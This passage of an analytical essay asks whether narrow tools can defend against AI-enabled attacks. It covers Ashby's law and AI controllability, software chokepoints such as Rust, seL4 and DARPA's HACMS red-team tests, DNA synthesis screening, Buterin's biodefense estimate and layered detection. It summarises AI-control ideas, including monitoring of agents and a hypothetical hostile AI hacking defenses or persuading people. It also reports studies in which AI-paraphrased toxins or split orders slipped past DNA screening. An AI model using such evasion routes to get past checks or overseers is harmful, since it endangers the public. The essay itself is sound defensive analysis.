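Most applications of the law to AI are about whether people can control the AI itself. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the law and Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem among the results that bear on this question. Under that theorem, a regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. These results set conditions for control, but they don't alone prove that people fail to meet them, because that depends on which outcomes people need to control and what information they can get.

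Ashby's proof doesn't measure how complicated either player is, though some writers take the law to be about complexity. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) builds on work by Yaneer Bar-Yam to propose a "law of requisite complexity", under which a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. If this were true of defense, a simple tool could hardly restrain a general AI, but a disconnected computer is much simpler than the attacks it stops.

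*Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) uses the entropy version of Ashby's law in a theory of how to build general AI. On this theory, a system whose outputs don't match the variety of its environment will struggle to achieve precise outcomes. That may be a good reason to make an AI versatile if it has to do many exact jobs. But a defender can often accept a wide range of outcomes as long as none is catastrophic.

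In online discussions of AI safety, people also cite the law as a reason to doubt that humans can control more capable systems. One person who cited it this way explained that the point was about channel capacity, not the complexity a controller needs. On this account, advanced AIs create the disturbances, and people can correct for those disturbances only as far as the capacity of their communication channel allows. Another writer worries that people think too slowly to keep up with the decisions a growing AI system would bring them. An overseer who only has to decide whether to switch a system off needs two responses, but may need to know a great deal to choose correctly between them.

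*The CASE Framework* applies similar reasoning to companies that run many AI agents. It reports the argument that a one-time audit can't be the only oversight, because the agents choose their own paths. This is plausible, since an agent may later do something the auditors had no chance to examine. The argument supports continuous monitoring, which several narrow programs could share.

Chin and colleagues treat requisite variety as one of four things anyone needs to be in control. They also describe a trade-off that affects general defenders. More variety makes a system better at dealing with disturbances, but it can make it harder to keep the system's goals in line with its owners' goals. Rules that enforce alignment usually reduce what the system will do. A defensive AI with permission to shut down servers and freeze bank accounts has more responses than one that can only send alerts, but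 it can also do more harm if it pursues the wrong goal.

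## Chokepoints in software that narrow tools can hold

A tool that can only block something or let it through can't do much harm if it goes wrong. It can still stop many attacks if it is placed at a chokepoint that they all have to pass. The evidence from software is unusually good, because people have built such tools and then hired experts to attack them.

### How routes come to share a step

A graph gives an exact definition of a chokepoint. Each point in the graph is a situation the attacker can be in, such as having a program running on someone's phone, and each arrow is a step from one situation to another. A route is a chain of arrows from the start to the harm. A cut is a set of steps that includes at least one from every route, so a defender who blocks the whole cut blocks every route. A chokepoint is a cut with only one step, but a defender can also block a cut of two or three steps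 by guarding each one.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how two computer scientists, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage, took over a car's software in 2010 and 2011. They found five ways in: plugging into the diagnostic port under the steering wheel, infecting a repair shop's computer, exploiting a flaw in the hands-free Bluetooth connection, phoning the unit that links the car to a monitoring service, and getting someone to play a doctored song on the CD player. All five led to the car's internal networks, which let the researchers replace the software on any of the car's computers.

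Suppose that an attacker wants to control the brakes, the engine or the steering. In a simplified graph there are 5 × 3 = 15 routes, and all of them share the two middle steps:

a way in → send commands on the internal network → install new software → brakes, engine or steering

| What the defender blocks | Routes that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| The CD player | 12 |
| Every way in except the CD player | 3 |
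| Sending commands on the internal network | 0 |
| Installing new software | 0 |

The graph shows that one defense at the point where the five ways in meet would be enough, so a defender doesn't have to treat them as separate and defend all five.

By Menger's theorem in graph theory, the smallest number of steps a defender must guard to block every route equals the largest number of routes that have no step in common. Any two of the 15 routes share both middle steps, so one guard is enough. If the attacker discovers a sixth way in, there are three more routes, but one guard is still enough. Broad skills help the attacker only if they lead to a route that avoids the guarded step. For example, if the brakes also obey ordinary commands from the network, an attacker can send false commands without changing the software. A guard on the network would still stop this attack, but a guard on new software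 would not.

### When a chokepoint holds

One way to guard the software step is with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each computer in the car would accept new software only if it carried the manufacturer's signature. Whether a guard like this works depends on four conditions.

1. No route goes around it.
2. A narrow check can decide what may pass. A simple calculation shows whether a signature is valid, but no simple calculation shows whether a program is harmful.
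3. The guard is present everywhere the step can happen, which here means on every computer in every car.
4. It withstands an attacker who studies it. A criminal can rewrite an email until it gets past a fraud filter, but knowing how signatures work doesn't help anyone forge one without the key.

A new feature of Android phones does well on the second condition and badly on the third. As Help Net Security's *Android 17 makes it harder for spyware to cover its tracks* (2026) explains, the phone can refuse new USB data connections while its screen is locked. It only has to check whether the screen is locked to stop even an unknown attack that needs such a connection. But only some phones have the feature, and their owners have to switch on the settings that activate it.

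### Memory-safe languages

Much of the older system software is written in C or C++, languages that leave the programmer responsible for using the computer's memory correctly. In a buffer overflow, a program might set aside space for 100 characters and then copy 200 into it, so that the extra 100 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the program run the attacker's own instructions, which is how the doctored song worked.

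A memory-safe language such as Rust blocks this step. Its compiler, which turns the programmer's code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks its memory rules and adds checks that stop a running program from reaching outside its allotted memory. The compiler needs no information about who might attack the program or why. Anderson had suggested that a single fix might remove a whole class of bugs, and Rust comes close to doing so.

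Google has been writing new parts of Android in Rust for several years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with a usual industry share of 70%. A share can also fall because other flaws become more common, so the number of flaws per line of code is a better measure. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

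One flaw is very little to base a rate on, and people have had less time to search the Rust code because it is newer. But even if five more such flaws turned up, the rate would be 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower than for C and C++.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in a program that reads image files. It got past Rust's rules because programmers can mark parts of their code as "unsafe", which lets them do things the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Vander Stoep considers banning them unworkable, since an operating system has to deal directly with hardware and with code in other languages. A second defense, Android's memory manager, made the flaw impossible to exploit. It had put forbidden zones around the buffer, so the overflow crashed the program instead of silently changing other data. Google fixed the flaw before any public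 release.

Anderson expected software companies to resist designs that made developers' work harder, but Rust seems to have made it easier at Google. Changes to Rust code spent about 25% less time in review than changes to C++ code, and Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. This matters for the third condition because companies are more likely to use a safer method everywhere if it also saves them work.

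The old code is still in use, though. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes a buffer overflow in the part of Android that makes preview images, in a file with a 2017 copyright notice. The flaw could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner touching anything, although there were no confirmed attacks when Google released the fix. About 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix, but it is unclear how many of them have the flaw.

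The modem, which connects a phone to the mobile network, has a similar problem. It runs its own software, which the main operating system's protections don't cover. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) reports that Google had added one component in Rust to modem software that contains tens of megabytes of C and C++ code. Attackers can still target that older code instead of the new component.

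Even a phone with no C or C++ code would have other kinds of flaws. A banking app written entirely in safe Rust could still show one customer another customer's account if the programmer forgot to check who was asking.

### Proving that code does what it should

Formal verification can rule out that kind of mistake too. Its users write a specification, a precise mathematical description of what a program should do, and then prove that the code meets it. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof. This addresses the problem Saltzer and Schroeder described, that running a system can't show it never does anything it shouldn't.

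The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that must have full control of the machine, while everything else runs with fewer privileges. Anderson had doubted that designers would soon make the critical part of a system small enough to check completely, but seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code. According to Fisher and colleagues, it took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. The proof has about 480,000 lines, and the team also spent nine person-years on its tools. seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, slightly more than the 206 an unverified rival needs.

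The seL4 project states that, since the team finished the proof in 2009, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. This record is self-reported, but the project also reports defects in code that the proofs don't cover, such as the code that starts the kernel. Those reports make the record more convincing because they show that people were looking for defects.

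The most direct test of these methods came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began by giving a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles and their documentation and source code. The hackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and then sending their own commands.

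Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of the quadcopter's software, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the new software was memory-safe and would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The second proof creates a chokepoint at the parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data, because every message from outside has to go through it. The red team got another six weeks with full knowledge of the design and failed to break in.

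For the next test, the researchers ran seL4 on the quadcopter and on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter. They divided the onboard computer into two partitions, one for critical software and one for an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera. They gave the red team complete control of the Linux partition. After six weeks, the team had not found a way out. When it attacked from that partition during a quadcopter flight, it destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying normally. DARPA later repeated the test on the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and the attackers again failed to get out of their partition.

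This is good evidence for the fourth condition, because the attackers knew the design and were free to try anything within the rules. But the rules excluded physical access and attacks on hardware, and one team's failure doesn't show that nobody could succeed. The accounts also come from people involved in the program. *The HACMS program* has three authors, two of whom worked at DARPA.

### What a proof leaves out

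A proof about software holds only if its assumptions are true. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors and 1,200 lines of startup code that the proof assumes are correct. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so a flaw in the software that controls them could let them overwrite the kernel.

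The proof that secrets don't leak also leaves out timing channels. Two programs on the same processor share parts of it, so one may be able to work out what the other is doing from how long its own operations take. Sison (2026) reports that earlier tests on one x86 and two Arm platforms found some of these channels impossible to close, because the chips had no instruction to clear some of the shared parts. Software alone can't fix this, so an attacker who can't break into the kernel may turn to the hardware under it.

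A test of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, shows the difference between verified and unverified code. The computer scientist John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in various compilers. He also found bugs in CompCert, but they were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, he found none in CompCert's verified middle part, while every other compiler he tested had bugs in the corresponding part.

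A specification can also be wrong. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) points out that many security rules are simple even though the software that enforces them is complicated. People then have much less to check by hand, but they can still make serious mistakes when they check it. Other rules are hard to write down. A proof that the payment tool in the cloned-voice case always followed its rule would not have protected the company, because the rule was wrong.

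### Keeping components apart

The helicopter's Linux partition shows that isolation can limit the damage from unverified code. An attacker may control one component completely and still be unable to reach the others. A defender can therefore make old code less dangerous by putting it in a compartment, without replacing it. The car had no such isolation, so a flaw in the CD player could affect the brakes.

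Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, trace most of the techniques needed for this to the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use a file or a device only if it has been given an unforgeable permission for it. A photo viewer would have permission only for the photos it displays, so an attacker who took it over could not read the owner's email.

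Peterson and colleagues think the obstacle is adoption, because an industry worth trillions of dollars is built on insecure foundations and can't start again. They suggest growing secure systems inside existing ones until the old parts become unnecessary, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They doubt a disaster would speed this up, because panicked people would probably put more effort into familiar methods that don't work.

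The software that separates compartments can also have flaws. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) lists several critical vulnerabilities in the Android component that keeps virtual machines apart. An attacker needed high privileges on the phone to use the most serious flaw in that component, but could then use it to gain further access. This is why it matters that seL4, unlike most isolation software, has a proof.

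Isolation also has to allow exceptions. Android lets accessibility services read the screen and press buttons in other apps, because some people with disabilities need this to use a phone. A malicious app with the same permission can read private data or stop the user from removing it, and Google told Help Net Security that this remains a main route for fraud. Android now limits the permission to verified accessibility tools, but only on phones with Advanced Protection mode turned on.

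### Logins that people cannot give away

Many attackers steal passwords instead of looking for flaws in software. They email people a link to a fake website and wait for someone to type a password. Training people to recognize these emails puts the defense at a weak point, because every email is a new attempt and the attacker needs only one person to make a mistake.

Phishing-resistant login defends against phishing at the login itself. When someone registers with a website, their phone or security key creates two linked codes, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a random number, and the device uses the private code to sign both this number and the site's address. The real site then checks both with the public code. A fake site has a different address, so it can't get a signature that the real site would accept.

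Suppose that 100,000 people receive a fraudulent email and 1% of them try to log in at the fake site. The attacker gets 1,000 accounts if those people use passwords, but none from these attempts if they use this kind of login, however convincing the email is. The device only has to compare addresses, so it doesn't need to understand persuasion.

The protection works only if there is no other way to log in. If the site still accepts a password as a backup, an attacker can ask the victim for it. If staff will reset a login after a phone call, the cloned-voice attack still works. Even without these alternatives, malicious software on the victim's computer can use the account once the victim has logged in, and a criminal who persuades a clerk to make a payment doesn't need to log in.

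Google has also tried to guard some of these routes. Its *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* describes how phones stop people from granting accessibility permissions or turning off the malware scanner during a call with an unknown number. Scammers use many different lies to get victims to change one of these settings, and the phone can block the change without identifying the lie. A scammer could still ask the victim to hang up before changing the setting. For scams that don't involve a setting, Google relies on AI that looks for signs of fraud in calls and messages. Recognizing fraud is much harder than comparing two addresses, and there may be no narrow check that can do it reliably.

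### Buterin's case that defense wins in the end

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that these defenses could eventually prevail even against superhuman AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario with an ending in which such an AI kills everyone. Buterin thinks *AI 2027* assumes that the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's stay about the same.

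He accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs at first. But if everyone can use such tools, developers can run them on their own software before release, so there should eventually be nothing left for the attacker to find. Better isolation also means that fewer lines of code have to be free of bugs. This reverses Anderson's example, in which Brian lost because he couldn't find the bugs fast enough.

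Buterin makes two exceptions. Some flaws will remain because what people want software to do is complicated and hard to describe accurately. Others will remain in software that isn't critical for security, because companies will use cheaper programming to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither applies to whether an attacker can "gain root access to the thing keeping us alive", where root access means complete control.

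The second exception is harmless only if the less important software is properly isolated. A car's CD player, for example, becomes critical for security if it is connected to the brakes. The first exception is more troublesome. The rule that nobody outside a partition may change its data is fairly easy to specify, and seL4's proofs cover it. But the people who run a power station must be able to change its settings, and it is much harder to specify which of their changes result from deception.

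Buterin's evidence for the trend is thin. He plots a decline in bugs per 1,000 lines of code with the best security techniques, but the data come from a survey he had an AI research tool compile. Google's figures for Rust are better evidence, though they cover one class of bugs at one company. Buterin says he is more optimistic than most experts in the field.

Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier are less confident. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, they write that attackers have long had the advantage and that AI could tip the balance completely. Like Buterin, they can imagine AI finding and repairing flaws before software reaches users, but they call this speculation. Buterin's claim about the end state is also little comfort while attackers have the new tools and most of the world still runs old code.

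### Are the tools that build these defenses narrow?

Once built, the kernel, the signature check and the login key each do one narrow job, and none needs AI to run. Building them takes much broader skills, and people with those skills are scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. At seL4's rate, proving 5 million lines of code correct would take about 5,500 person-years. Because verification takes so much work, people verify only the most important parts, though other verified systems have needed less work per line than seL4.

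Researchers are therefore trying to get general language models to write proofs. *PROMISE* (2026) uses them to propose steps for 223 theorems from the seL4 project, while the proof assistant Isabelle checks the results. All three models it tried were general ones, trained on text and code from many subjects. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) found that breadth alone was not enough. In its example, two reasoning models correctly identified a theorem as coming from seL4 but misapplied a technique specific to such proofs. The paper's own system also has Isabelle carry out each step, and uses other narrow tools to discard dead ends.

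In this arrangement the model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects any false proof it proposes, even a deliberate one. A defender can therefore get ideas from a general model without giving it control over anything.

Translations of old C code into Rust are harder to check. The compiler can confirm that the new code follows memory rules, at least outside unsafe blocks, but not that it does the same job as the old code. Someone has to test or prove that. Whether a model writes proofs or translations, no checker can confirm that the specification describes what people need. Someone has to understand thieves as well as software to notice that a limit on each payment won't stop a thief who makes many small ones. This is a reason for defenders to want broad knowledge, though a person or system can provide it while the defense is being designed.

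## Chokepoints against biological attack

A new toxin or virus designed with AI is only a computer file until someone makes the genetic material it describes. Laboratories commonly buy that material from companies that make DNA to order, so the sale looks like a chokepoint. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that researchers still consider the sale the key place to intercept misuse. Biology is also the domain that otto.barten and Martin rate as already strongly favoring offense, so a narrow defense that worked here would be important evidence on whether defense needs general AI.

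### How companies screen an order

A DNA sequence is a string of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides. When a DNA synthesis company receives an order, it compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, the newer standards agree that the company should verify every customer's identity and, if the order contains a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

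The sequence alone can't show whether an order is safe, because a vaccine laboratory and a poisoner might want the same gene. A match with a toxin is a reason to ask who wants it and why, and a person usually has to judge the answers. Checking the digital signature on a car's software doesn't take that judgment, because the signature is either valid or invalid. False alarms add to the work of screening orders. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test of BLAST, the leading program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin of concern.

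### Who has to screen

The United States issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010, and in 2024 it told institutions with federal research money to buy only from companies that screen orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the White House policy that replaced the 2024 rules on 5 November 2026. From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, anyone with federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by NIST, a federal standards agency. It must also verify customers and report flagged orders. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

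The policy doesn't cover private buyers, which matters because an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out that US law already forbids sellers to supply certain toxin and export-controlled sequences to unauthorized people, so they have to check even private buyers' orders for at least those sequences.

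Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law of this kind. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of the American companies that make synthetic DNA signed it too. Companies that screen have a reason to want such a law, because they compete with companies that save money by not screening.

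The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. The act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen, with penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, an advisory group would monitor new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. Screening is voluntary in the United Kingdom. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* compares the American rules with the UK government's October 2024 guidance, which applies to all users and providers and asks companies to have customers update their information every 18 months.

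Most of the world's DNA synthesis companies have no obligation to screen orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, since the largest companies, including some in China, commonly screen, and others may screen without saying so publicly. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think a screening rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep those customers.

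An attacker's order is unlikely to be typical, though, because the attacker can choose the least strict provider. Zakaria and colleagues argue that this provider determines how well everyone is protected, which is another case of the weakest-link rule.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects, set goals that take this into account. By 2030 they want more than 80% of companies to screen orders, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which companies might let an order through.

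Suppose Sentinel Bio reaches these goals, and the 90% applies to the companies that screen. An attacker who picks a company at random then has a 72% chance of failure (0.8 × 0.9). If the attacker tries three companies and the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one fills the order (1 - 0.72³) and a 98% chance that at least one flags it (1 - 0.28³). Refusing a suspicious order therefore achieves much less than reporting it. The new US policy makes screeners report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and Monrad and colleagues want to develop better ways to pass on such warnings.

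### A test with AI-designed proteins

These figures hold only if the software recognizes harmful sequences. It mostly checks for resemblance to known threats, so a harmful protein that looks unfamiliar might get through. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) tested whether someone could use AI to exploit this weakness. The Microsoft-led team included people from DNA manufacturers and from the firms that write screening software.

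The researchers used freely available AI design programs to "paraphrase" proteins of concern, which means changing the sequence while trying to keep the shape and therefore the function. They then ran the results through the screening tools that DNA companies use. Thousands of variants got through, and some tools did much worse than others. The toolmakers wrote updates during the project. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an account of the same work, reports that after the updates the tools detected, on average, 97% of the variants that seemed more likely to work.

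The team judged the variants by computer and did not make the proteins, so some of the missed 3% might be harmless, and some of the variants that looked useless might work. The figure is also an average over tools, and an attacker would prefer to face the worst one.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later experiment with harmless proteins gave some evidence that current design programs can't yet make a protein that is different enough to escape the updated tools and still works. Wittmann and colleagues themselves tested whether four updated tools could recognize the variants from short fragments. Two did so reliably without further changes. One missed too many and another raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Most of the tools had already caught these variants when whole, so the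 test doesn't show how well they would recognize fragments of designs they had missed when whole.

Narrow tools did better here than the breadth argument would predict. AI revealed a gap that the tools' makers hadn't foreseen, and they largely closed it before anyone is known to have exploited it. But friendly experts found the gap and warned them.

The same team expects its success to fade. They write that existing screening tools will be ineffective if AI learns to design working proteins that hardly resemble anything in the databases. A tool could instead try to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because the laws of physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction of possible sequences to work as proteins, and a model can learn the pattern. It proposes starting with toxins as the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say that no such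 tool is ready for use.

Short fragments set a harder limit on screening, since one fragment may contain too little information to show what it is for. The screener would need to know what else the customer had ordered, and from whom. Greater intelligence wouldn't make up for that missing information, as with the general in Ashby's exercise.

### Ways around the screen

Companies generally don't have that information because each keeps its own records. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which an invented organization with no laboratory ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 providers. Thirty-six shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry group committed to screening. This is a seam like the one in the cloned-voice example. The result is also stronger evidence of weakness than the protein test, since the pieces came from a known virus and the team did not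 need AI to disguise them.

A shared record of orders would help, but companies may hesitate to exchange information about their customers. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a safe harbor, a legal protection for companies that share this information. Zakaria and colleagues say that software that considers several orders together is at an early stage.

Some laboratories don't have to order DNA because they can print it themselves with a benchtop synthesizer. The new US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This closes part of the gap in principle, but machines bought outside the policy don't have to work this way. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They also warn that screening only gene-length orders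 isn't enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces.

An attacker may also try to obtain an existing pathogen or hire another laboratory. Sentinel Bio has therefore started a program on further chokepoints: live pathogens, contract laboratories and automated laboratories. These routes share no step with a DNA order, so each needs its own safeguard. Monrad and colleagues admit that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would give it lower priority if it did.

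### Barriers that work on any pathogen

The other kind of defense acts after a pathogen has been released, and most of it works regardless of what the pathogen is. A filter traps particles from the air whether the virus inside them is old, new or designed by AI. Ventilation carries airborne particles out of the room. Far-ultraviolet lamps inactivate microbes in a room with light that hardly penetrates human skin, and a well-fitting respirator protects its wearer even in a building that has none of these measures.

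Like the shell of Ashby's tortoise, these barriers don't depend on a list of threats. Inventing a thousand new viruses doesn't help an attacker get past an air filter if they all travel in airborne particles that it catches. Screening has to recognize each attack, so it gets weaker as AI makes attacks more varied. However, screening can prevent an outbreak, whereas barriers only limit one.

Sequencing wastewater and air, which means reading whatever genetic material is in a sample, lies between the two. Vitalik Buterin points out that PCR, the method of many Covid tests, can't find an unknown virus because it looks for sequences chosen in advance. Sequencing can find one, but sewage is full of unfamiliar, harmless microbes, so a person or a program still has to pick out the important one. A sequence that becomes more common every week is suspicious even if nobody knows what it does. By then,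 however, people are already infected, and the warning helps only if others act on it.

### Buterin's 18-fold estimate

In his reply to *AI 2027*, where an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons that spread quietly, Buterin estimates how much such defenses could achieve together. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can stay at home, might cut it by another factor of 3. Strengthening the immune system of the airways might add a factor of 1.5. The product is

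4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

He rounds this to "perhaps 10-20x" and thinks it would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. In a population without immunity, each measles case is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 people. Dividing by 18 gives 0.67 to 1, so the claim just about holds. At a factor of 10, the lower end of Buterin's range, each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people and the disease would spread.

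The three factors are guesses, and Buterin cites no measurements. A laboratory can measure how quickly a filter or lamp clears a room, but that alone doesn't give the factor of 4, because people also infect each other in homes, in cars and across a table. The factor of 3 depends on whether infected people stay at home. One also can't simply multiply the factors if the measures overlap. For example, office filters do little about a worker who has already learned of the infection and stayed away.

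Small changes in the guesses make a large difference. The table starts from a disease as contagious as measles, at 15 infections per case.

| Assumption | Reduction in transmission | Infections per case |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors are right | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Better air gives a factor of 2 instead of 4 | 9-fold | 1.7 |
| Better air reaches only half the places where infections happen | 7.2-fold | 2.1 |
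| The tests miss the new disease | 6-fold | 2.5 |
| Each measure affects only half of transmission | 2.9-fold | 5.2 |

The third row shows why coverage is important. Filters cut transmission to a quarter where people have installed them, but the other half of transmission continues as before. That leaves 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original, a reduction by a factor of only 1.6. The last row applies the same calculation to all three measures and assumes that the gaps in each are independent of the gaps in the others. Partial coverage still has some value, because the three measures together would reduce a disease from 2.5 infections per case to about 0.9, and it would die out.

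The fourth row separates out the part of the estimate that depends on detection. Better air and stronger immunity could work against a pathogen that nobody had identified, but a test has to detect that something is wrong with a person. If an AI designed a disease to escape the tests, the 18-fold reduction would shrink to 4 × 1.5 = 6-fold. The breadth argument therefore still applies to part of Buterin's estimate.

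### Where the barriers fall short

Installing filters and lamps in most of the world's buildings would take years. Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. But he argues that in the world *AI 2027* describes, if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. This is a good reply to that scenario, provided that the second AI is on the defenders' side. It doesn't address the risk that someone gets dangerous assistance from AI before the buildings are equipped.

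Clean air also doesn't stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects, or toxins delivered directly. An attacker who knows the air is well defended may choose one of these instead. But a toxin doesn't reproduce, so the number of victims is limited by how much the attacker can make and deliver. The barriers avoid the need to recognize every pathogen, but each covers only some of the routes into the body. Buterin's estimate excludes mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). He thinks neither could produce the sudden, complete victory in *AI 2027*.

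He doesn't promise that the defenders would win easily either, and expects a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous. But he thinks weaker defenses could still deter an attack. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if it saw a high probability that the attack would partly fail, though the same risk may not deter a terrorist with nothing to lose.

Buterin's defenses also depend on three conditions outside biology: the attacking AI does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and has not persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. Hacking is a threat to a network of sensors and instant tests, but not to a plain air filter, which has no software. Somebody still has to pay for the filter and install it, and an AI with enough influence over public opinion could prevent that without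 knowing any biology.

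## Layered defenses and the attacker's need to stay hidden

Many attacks have no step as easy to guard as the installation of unsigned software. Against these, a defender can rely on several imperfect layers. The attacker has to get past every layer unnoticed, so it is the attacker, not the defender, who has to be lucky every time. A defender who notices an attack halfway through may still be able to stop it.

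### The intruder's dilemma

The security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, accepted that an intruder usually needs only one weak computer to get into a company's network. But intruders leave traces, and the defender needs to detect only one to start responding. Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma, and it gets worse as the attack spreads to more computers and leaves more traces.

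David Bianco of the security company Splunk calls the same idea the attacker's dilemma in his slides for *Five Lies and a Truth* (2022). Four of the five "lies", such as the claim that defenders have to get it right every time, closely resemble the principles in Howard and LeBlanc's handbook.

The calculation is the same as for many domains, but with the attacker's and defender's roles exchanged. If an attack takes s steps and each independently has a probability d of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 - (1 - d)^s. With 20 steps and a 5% chance of an alarm at each, the defender gets a warning 64% of the time. The would-be buyer of dangerous DNA who tried several companies likewise risked raising an alarm at each one.

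Dan Guido had used the phrase "attacker's dilemma" for something else in *C2* (2014), a message to a security mailing list. He argued that attackers have to prioritize some methods over others because their resources are limited. Cheap AI agents weaken Guido's version by making it affordable to try many methods. They weaken Bejtlich's version less, because each attempt can still leave traces.

An alarm is useful only if someone can see it. Bejtlich acknowledged that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can observe, and that other departments often control this. In the cloned-voice case, the attacker left traces at every step, but none of the company's tools checked for them.

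The attacker also needs to stay hidden only until the harm is done. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), on his blog TaoSecurity, Bejtlich conceded that intruders are harder to detect if they leave sooner and take less, but he thought both changes were good for the defender. That is reasonable for theft, where a short visit usually means a smaller loss. But someone who wants to wreck a power station or release a pathogen may need only a few minutes once the preparations are complete, so the defender's best chance is to notice the preparations.

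### How weak defenses combine

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, modeled what happens if AI lets attackers make huge numbers of attempts and is creative enough to make each one different. Today's worms and botnets also attack on a large scale, but every copy tries much the same thing, so a defense that stops one copy usually stops them all.

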